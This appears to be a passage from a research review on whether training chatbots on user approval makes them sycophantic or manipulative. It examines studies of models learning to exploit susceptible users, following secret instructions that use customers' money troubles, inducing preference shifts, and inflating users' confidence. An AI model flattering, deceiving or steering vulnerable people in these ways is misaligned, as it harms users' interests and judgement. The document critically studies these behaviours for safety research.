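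Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users need to behave like the simulated ones. That is plausible, since some people do reward validation, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be among all the other ratings a company collects. Testing this on real users would be expensive and could hurt them. The small model is also a poor guide to current models, which may be better at resisting the pressure or at spotting susceptible people.

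The closest replication supports both possibilities. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated that half, then compared this gap with the model's size:

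| Setting | Correlation between model size and the gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice | +0.81 |
| Politics | +0.72 |

Larger models targeted susceptible people less than smaller models did in the therapy setting, but more in the other two. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the difference between therapy and advice to the prompts. The therapy prompt identified the model as a therapist and described the user's weaknesses openly, and larger models responded more cautiously. In the advice setting, the model had to infer from the user's tone that they wanted validation, and larger models were better at inferring this.

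Safety training, rather than size, protected the models. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it were about as exploitative as the smallest safety-trained ones. The training method may also have helped. It compared a few replies to the same prompt, so it mostly reinforced replies the model already tended to write. Williams and colleagues instead picked the extremes from a large batch, where one rare harmful reply could have a big influence. Harmful replies could earn high ratings, but so could safe ones, such as asking the user a question.

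El and Zou (2025) found a related effect in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained two 8-billion-parameter models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content such as misrepresentation or disinformation increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Some increases were small in absolute terms. One model's sales texts misrepresented the product 2.3% of the time before training and 2.6% after. Real people preferred that model's post-training texts in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in approval wasn't limited to simulated customers, but misrepresentation was too rare to explain much of that preference.

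Newer models can use what people disclose about themselves to steer them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models under secret instructions to steer customers towards an option that the model would not otherwise recommend. One model normally told airline customers to take a $420 refund over a $150 voucher. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher to a customer who was short of money, and gave the shortage as the reason. Twelve models used customers' distress or money troubles in this way, while GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever followed the secret goal. The instructions came from a prompt rather than from training on ratings, so the study shows that the ability is common, but not that user feedback would lead models to use it.

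### Systems that change their users

None of these experiments shows a chatbot lastingly changing what someone wants. The theory of how that could happen comes mainly from research on recommendation systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with a system whose developers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. The system can improve by predicting clicks better or by changing its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions. It can also happen without changing anyone's mind, for example if a news site drives away moderate readers and keeps partisan ones.

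Developers often assume that a system trained only on immediate results has no reason to change its users, because the benefit would come later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its payoff depends on its previous choice:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

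Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A program that always defects gets −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating represents giving up reward now to change future conditions, so a program that learns only from its current reward should defect, and simple learners did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Cooperation now often spread, although the reward rules were the same and each program still learned only from its current reward.

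A company could do something similar by accident. It might train a feed to predict the next click, run several versions for a month and keep the one with the best results. If one version happened to make its users more predictable, the company would be more likely to keep it.

In a toy news recommender, the same selection procedure made predictions more accurate and made users' interests drift faster and further. The researchers had written the drift into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can speed up drift, not that real feeds cause it. They also tried moving each program between separate copies of its environment, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This largely worked in the simple game but failed in the news recommender.

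Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a new feed would change users' preferences before a company launches it. Their method learns from past behaviour how preferences respond to what users see, then compares the feed's predicted effect with that of random recommendations. In their simulation, a feed trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and a feed trained only for immediate engagement did so less strongly. Penalising departures from the random baseline reduced the effect while keeping some engagement. The penalty also discourages harmless or welcome changes, such as a user discovering a new interest, because they depart from the baseline too.

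### Which preferences should count?

A developer would have to say which changes are bad in order to penalise only those. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant cannot respect both wishes.

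Standard training has one fixed formula for how good an outcome is. Carroll and colleagues let the formula depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's own actions can change. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he saw them he would become a believer and want more. The first one scores −100 by his present preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. If showing him nothing scores 0, then n conspiracy items in a row score

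−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

From the third item onwards, a system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment does better by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a permanent change between two states of mind. A system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the changed person would give a higher average score than the unchanged person ever could.

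Limiting a system to short-term planning rules out slow forms of influence, but it also leaves the system with no incentive to avoid clickbait, whose harms come later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement the system should serve, and find a serious cost in each.

| Preferences that count | Attraction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | They are the one living through it | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
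| Those they have at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Those they had at the start | A change of mind earns nothing in itself | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those they would have developed without the system | People can still grow | The system can't help them grow further, and may still influence them badly |
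| Those at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | No manipulation | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those at the present moment, with no planning ahead | No long schemes | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One set chosen as correct | A clear standard | Someone has to choose it |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | No version of the person is worse off | Often only inaction passes |

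A system can change people for the worse even if it serves the preferences they started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into writing, and he would hate being a poet. The assistant would have succeeded by his original preferences, but it would have made him unhappy and would keep him that way.

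They compare ordinary RLHF to using people's final preferences, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. The comparison explains why flattery can raise ratings, but it is looser than the examples of Bob and Derek, because being briefly won over by a confident answer is different from coming to want different things.

We can't determine mathematically which influence is acceptable. Suppose Bob's system offers him difficult music instead of conspiracy theories, and he dislikes it at first but later loves it. The scores could be the same in both cases, but many people would call this one an education. The cases differ in how the change came about and whether Bob had good reasons for it, and his ratings don't show either.

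Later work tries to account for why people's judgements change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow people's later moral judgements if they result from deliberation, and should treat random inconsistency as noise. To do this, a developer would need to know why each answer changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction. If so, there may be no untouched set of preferences for a system to discover. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole populations, whose values also shift between generations.

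Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes count. But a friend usually knows some of the person's history, and isn't trained by rewards to do whatever earns the most approval.

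## Do agreeable systems weaken people's judgement?

A chatbot's flattery can give someone a wrong opinion or make them worse at forming opinions. Suppose Maya quarrels with her sister and a chatbot assures her that she did nothing wrong. If she believes it, the chatbot has distorted her judgement of that quarrel, but a blunt friend could still correct her. Her evaluative capacity, meaning her lasting ability to judge what is true, good or worth wanting, has weakened only if she also becomes worse at judging later quarrels on her own. There is good evidence that agreeable chatbots distort particular judgements, but much less evidence that they weaken this capacity.

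Agreeable systems can distort even sound judgement. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model of an "ideal Bayesian", a hypothetical person who responds to new evidence perfectly rationally. In the model, even this person spirals into delusion when a sycophantic chatbot keeps approving bolder versions of a hunch.

Agreement alone can mislead a careful reasoner. In a hypothetical case, someone gives a hunch a 50% chance of being true and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to endorse a true hunch as a false one. Each independent endorsement doubles the odds, so after five the odds are 32 to 1 and the person is 97% sure. But some chatbots endorse almost anything. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that a user who asks whether films are getting longer will probably hear yes, and so will one who asks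 whether they are getting shorter. Such endorsements are no evidence that the hunch is true, so the person should still be at 50%. The person's only mistake was misjudging the chatbot, so learning how it behaves would be enough to correct the belief.

### Value capture and moral deskilling

Two ideas from philosophy describe how judgement itself might suffer. In *Value Capture*, C. Thi Nguyen (2024) tells of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that the friends never consciously decided to put steps first.

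Value capture happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their reasoning. Nguyen's examples include Twitter likes, citation rates and grade averages. People adopt such numbers because they are easy to reason with and to defend to others. They then rely on these ready-made values and stop adjusting their values in light of their own experience.

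Value capture applies most directly to social networks, where people see how many likes their own posts get. A woodworker might start posting to share what she enjoys making and end up choosing projects for the likes. Her behaviour then matches the platform's metric only because the metric changed what she wanted, so it doesn't prove that the metric was right. A chatbot shows its user no score, so its flattery isn't value capture in itself.

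Moral deskilling is closer to the worry about chatbots. Green's *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling* defines it as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. The idea comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who applied it to soldiers and autonomous weapons in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she argues that people need moral skills before they can develop practical wisdom and good character. If Maya asks a chatbot to settle every quarrel, she gets little practice at seeing her sister's side. Vallor thinks technology could also improve moral skills, but she doubts that market forces currently favour this.

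In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) thinks technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing good traits. Neither explanation has much data to support it. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), most of the literature on moral deskilling is conceptual.

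Another reply is that losing a skill to a good tool need not be a loss. Calculators have made most people worse at long division, and few of them mind. This is a fair answer to the claim that delegating a task is harmful in itself, but it works less well for judgement, because people need some judgement to tell whether an adviser is any good. A driver who follows bad directions notices on reaching the wrong street, but Maya may never find out that she should have apologised. A sycophantic chatbot is also not a good tool for this purpose, because its answer, unlike a calculator's, depends on who is asking.

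### Advice about personal conflicts

The most detailed evidence on distorted judgement comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They study what they call social sycophancy, which is affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than a factual claim. They first gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Another language model then judged whether each reply approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

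| Prompts | Number | Approval by people | Approval by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48 points higher |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

The study's best-known result is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be the average of the last column, which would make it a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. People's affirmation rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts that the community had condemned.

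These rates also leave out replies with no clear verdict. For the typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts counted. A 47% rate therefore means the model approved of about one in ten of all the harmful statements, which is still bad.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit in which readers had found the poster at fault, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or critical chatbot for eight turns. All participants then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after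 sycophantic replies than after critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, participants who had received approval felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends than those who had received criticism. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

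A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to either rating. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a person also made no significant difference, although they trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it. Labelling AI advice would therefore probably not protect people.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic model 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. A company that trained on these ratings would reward replies that made people less willing to apologise.

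Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more in their own conversations. In these ratings, people discussing their own conflicts preferred the sycophantic replies by 0.46 points out of 7, but people who only imagined a conflict preferred them by 0.64 and 0.90 points, so there is no sign that a personal stake strengthens the preference. This is not a fair test, though, because a live chat differs from a single written reply in too many ways.

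Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval, so the experiments only compare approval with criticism. Some of the difference in results may come from criticism lowering people's confidence. In the live chat, nobody checked who had been at fault, and some participants may have deserved the reassurance. The experiments with imagined conflicts avoid that problem, but participants had no real relationship at stake.

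Participants gave their answers straight after a single session. The effects therefore show that flattery changes what people think about the matter they have just discussed, but they do not establish a lasting loss of judgement.

### Political opinions and self-image

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which had instructions to validate their views, instructions to question them, or no special instructions. A control group chatted with it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

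Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable chatbot did the opposite. A chat about pets served as the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People can't all be better than average, so these self-ratings are stronger evidence of distortion than the political attitudes, which may be extreme and still right.

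The third experiment separated two things sycophantic chatbots do. Some versions gave facts on only one side of the issue, while others validated or disagreed with the user without giving any facts. Rathje and colleagues found that the one-sided facts made people more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. So a developer could remove the validation and leave most of the effect on people's opinions. Users might enjoy the chatbot less, but they would have no more reason to notice its slant.

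People were poor at noticing sycophancy. They saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study likewise often called a sycophantic model "objective" or "fair".

Some users notice when a chatbot flatters them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users described giving ChatGPT deliberately bad business ideas, pretending to be someone else, and checking its answers against other chatbots. Some users dealing with trauma or isolation valued the affirmation and sought it out. The posts show that people can learn to test a chatbot, but they don't show how many do, because users who never notice the flattery have no reason to complain about it.

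### Is warmth being mistaken for flattery?

An adviser can disagree with someone while using language that shows they have considered that person's view. Psychologists call this kind of language "conversational receptiveness", and earlier research has linked it to greater persuasiveness and less escalation of conflict. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, argue that common measures of social sycophancy penalise such language.

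Isley and colleagues examined four measures of sycophancy: validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing, and positivity. The first three come from ELEPHANT, an earlier test by Cheng and others. Among replies that told a Reddit poster they were in the wrong, those with higher sycophancy scores tended to be more receptive, with a correlation of 0.64. Isley and colleagues then had a model rewrite human replies to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply.

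In a further experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive versions that reached the same verdict. They rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to these versions, though nobody measured whether posters would. The gain for AI replies, which were already fairly receptive, was only 0.13 points. The preference for receptive versions also held among participants who thought the poster was at fault.

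The objection is convincing against measures of tone, but it doesn't apply to the main measure in the *Science* paper, which is whether a reply approves of the user's action, however gently it is worded. Cheng and colleagues' own results fit this distinction, since a reply's verdict changed people's judgement but its warmth did not. They do not appear to have published a response to Isley and colleagues.

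Isley and colleagues also found that even when both the top Reddit comment and a model had found the poster at fault, participants thought the poster was not at fault 27% of the time. Some of the approval that Cheng and colleagues counted against the models in their *Science* paper may therefore have been reasonable. But they got similar results when they used crowd workers' verdicts instead of Reddit's, so this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

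The models have also changed. Isley and colleagues presented each conflict to models twice, once in the user's own words and once as a story about other people, and checked whether they blamed the user less when the user told it. A score of 0.5 means no favouritism. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the open model Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. This is encouraging, though a model that excused everyone equally would also score 0.5.

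Telling the models to be more receptive raised their deference scores, from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini. The scores hardly changed (0.48 and 0.50) when the models wrote their replies first and then softened the wording with a separate tool.

A supportive manner may help people reason. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), groups discussed moral questions with a supportive AI teammate, a contrarian one or none. People in groups with the supportive teammate backed up or qualified more of their claims, with an average score of 0.86 compared with 0.76 in groups without AI. The contrarian teammate made no difference. The scores come from the discussions, so they don't show whether anyone reasoned better afterwards.

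### What happens when the AI is taken away

A lasting change of opinion does not necessarily make someone worse at moral reasoning. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. Their judgements shifted, and the shift was even larger two weeks later. The participants did not realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. This small study of deliberate persuasion measured what people thought about particular scenarios and did not test their moral reasoning.

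To test whether people have lost capacity, researchers give them AI help, remove it, and see how well they do on new problems. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments of this kind, with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, preloaded with the solutions, so participants could get each one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning. The other group never had AI. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions.

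| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. When the second experiment used a test without AI to decide whom to drop, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

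How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done equally well at the start. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have done worse because they cared less about the task.

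The design makes it hard to distinguish reduced ability from reduced effort, because participants' pay didn't depend on their answers and they could skip problems without penalty. People who had just lost access to an AI that did the work may have been irritated rather than less able. The control group had also spent the session practising, so part of the gap is probably learning that the AI group missed rather than skill it lost. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, and acknowledge that they can't say whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

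They also cite evidence of longer-lasting effects. Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed to guide students reduced the harm. Barcaui found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. Budzyń and colleagues raised the same concern in an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI.

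In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested people's judgement of what is true more directly than fraction problems do. They asked 67 people to tell real news items from fabricated ones in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

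The chatbot improved people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. Their accuracy on the new items straight afterwards was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and nearly all the fall came from failing to spot fabricated items. The paper emphasises this result, but accuracy at the start of each session, before any contact with the chatbot, is a better measure of lasting ability. It fell by 6.8 points, and the true change could be anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of nearly 2. Rani and colleagues had no control group, so participants may simply have grown tired of the study.

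The study better supports the more modest conclusion that a month of correct answers from a chatbot didn't teach people to find the answers themselves, though about a quarter of participants came to believe it had.

None of these experiments on lost ability used a sycophantic AI. Liu and colleagues' assistant gave correct solutions, and Rani and colleagues' chatbot contradicted people when they were wrong. The experiments with sycophantic chatbots measured opinions and intentions rather than ability. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks, but they studied how people approached their closest relationships.

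Good evidence of weakened judgement would have to combine the two kinds of study. Researchers could randomly assign people to a sycophantic assistant, a candid one or none for several months, then take the assistants away. Some weeks later, everyone would judge conflicts and claims that were new to them, and be paid for accuracy. If the group with the sycophantic assistant did worse than both other groups, and worse than before the study, the result would be hard to explain as a changed opinion or a bad mood.

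### From weaker judges to worse training data

When companies train chatbots on users' reactions, any damage to people's judgement could also affect later models. Users who have grown surer of themselves may reward agreement more strongly, and those who have stopped checking answers will approve more wrong ones. The next model would then learn from worse feedback and influence the same people.

A small change in how strongly people prefer agreement could have a large effect on the systems trained on their ratings. In the earlier example, an assistant agrees with a user's false statement 20% of the time before training, and its raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45. With the drift penalty β set at 0.2, training raises the rate of agreement to 41%. If flattery has since shifted the raters' preference to 60 to 40, the same training raises the rate from 20% to 65%.

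But a second round of training with the original raters would also raise the model's agreement rate from 41% to 65%. So a chatbot becoming more sycophantic with each version does not prove that its users' judgement is getting worse. Ratings will also favour flattery more if users who dislike it leave, even if nobody's judgement has changed.

Cheng and colleagues warn of a loop in which training and engagement metrics both reinforce sycophancy, and they think training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more appeasing. They showed that people prefer the sycophantic model, but neither they nor Rathje, Liu, Rani and their colleagues measured whether using it makes people's later ratings worse. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI entrenched people's biases, which is evidence that these systems can affect people's judgement. Nobody seems to have measured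 how that altered judgement affects the next model.

Researchers could measure this effect without training a full chatbot. They would randomly assign people to use either a sycophantic or a candid assistant for some weeks, then have both groups compare the same pairs of replies, some containing known errors. They would fit a separate reward model to each group's choices and see which model scored agreeable falsehoods higher. The effect would probably be weaker in a commercial system, because companies train on more than users' reactions. But paid annotators presumably use chatbots in their own lives too, so their judgement could also be affected.

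## Do ratings given in the moment match people's longer-term interests?

People with sound judgement can like a reply today and think less of it a month later. Companies collect thumbs-up, hearts and side-by-side choices within moments of a reply, before anyone knows what effect it will have. If first reactions fade or reverse, training on them produces a chatbot that makes a good first impression but may offer users little beyond that.

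### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how people's reactions to a chatbot change with use. They paid 2,028 British adults to talk to one for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and behaved as if they wanted to get to know the user.

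To vary the warmth, the researchers used pairs of warm and cold replies to find a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model towards warmth when added to its internal activity:

steered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector

They set λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, as a drug trial tests several doses. Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can override them in conversation. When simulated users asked for a change of manner, a strongly steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models following written instructions moved by about four points.

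The researchers also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference between warm and cold versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Likeable, average over the month | +5.4 |
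| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Felt understood | +10.3 |
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The engagement gap narrowed because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 as people got used to them. A company that relied on first-session ratings would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. It would still be right that people found the warm versions more engaging, since they did so even at the end.

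The choice of question mattered as well as the timing. People rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout the month, so a company that asked only about helpfulness would have had no reason to make its chatbot warmer.

People gave the highest ratings to moderate warmth (λ = 0.5), and the warmest version put some of them off. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the typical 2025 release scored about 0.28, and warmth had been rising each year. They suggest that training on preferences from single conversations may explain the rise, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

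Steering affected the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Participants may therefore have enjoyed the model partly because it agreed with them.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure someone takes in an experience, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. People usually like what they want, but a heavy smoker, for example, may crave every cigarette and enjoy few of them.

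Kirk and colleagues think something similar happened in their trial. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot, and wanting by how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with warmer ones, while people felt less understood each week. For 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while wanting rose, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency. This pattern was more common with the warm versions, by about one extra person in every 23. The difference was larger, at one extra person in every 11, when people who discussed personal matters with a warm version were compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one.

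The word "dependency" is too strong for this evidence. The main classification looked only at whether each person's ratings were rising or falling, so slight changes were enough to meet it. Wanting was measured with a single survey question. The overall rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect regret that the chatbot was going away rather than craving.

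The researchers also measured behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them an unpaid chance to say goodbye. About 44% accepted. Their odds of accepting were twice those of 1,506 people in a companion study who had used the chatbot only once. But people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, so familiarity may explain the goodbyes more than warmth does.

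Warmth had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. Participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social contact before and after the month. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (margin of error 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (margin of error 0.06), which rules out all but small average effects. Warm versions lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 straight after a conversation, but the lift shrank over the month.

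After a month, people who discussed personal matters with a chatbot had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with participants in the single-use study, the personal group was no worse off and the policy group was slightly better off. Talking to a chatbot about their problems may therefore have taken the place of other conversations that would have helped people more. The comparison with the single-use study is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the studies.

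The result matters more for chatbots that people use for emotional support than for products they use for entertainment, which don't have to improve anyone's health. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for support or company in the previous year, mostly general assistants such as ChatGPT. Earlier research by De Freitas and others found that AI companions relieve loneliness, so the evidence is mixed. A separate trial by Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off for it in the long run.

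Memory of earlier conversations barely affected the ratings. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found something similar when 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. A company that tests a new feature in one session can easily miss the larger effect of using the product at all.

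### Risky conversations with Claude

Researchers pay trial participants to talk about set topics. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people do of their own accord by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who led this work at Anthropic, also led the 2023 study of sycophancy.

They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulating her. Claude might confirm a false suspicion. It might tell her to put protecting herself first, when she cares more about talking things through. Or it might write an angry message that she sends and later regrets. The definition concerns one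 situation, so she could be excellent at evaluating things and still be disempowered in this sense.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 read each relevant conversation and rated the risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives the rates of severe risk in its summary of the study:

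| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | A typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms that relatives and officials are stalking the user |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and says the user must leave |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Claude scripts every message to a love interest, and the user sends them |

Severe cases are rare, but at that rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them a day involving beliefs alone. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. In most cases, Claude told people what to do or whether they were in the wrong because they asked, rather than pushing them unprompted.

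The rates depend on Claude's ratings of the conversations. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a "mild" rating from one and a "moderate" rating from the other count as agreement. Claude may also miss the same kinds of mistakes it makes when giving advice.

### What the thumbs recorded

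To see whether users approved of risky conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same risk ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of these conversations overall, and to a higher share of those with a moderate or severe risk, whether the risk concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

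The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had happened. Approval was below average where users seemed to have made value judgements or taken actions that were not really their own. One typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition". But approval stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief.

The low approval is less informative than it looks, because the researchers often recognised these cases by the regret the user expressed in the conversation, and people expressing regret will naturally give fewer thumbs-up. The result for false beliefs is more troubling. Someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory has no reason to rate the conversation poorly, so more ratings from that person would not reveal the mistake.

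These ratings don't establish that people prefer risky replies. Only some users press the rating buttons, and they may do so mainly after very good or very bad conversations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts did include that comparison, and people preferred the flattering reply.

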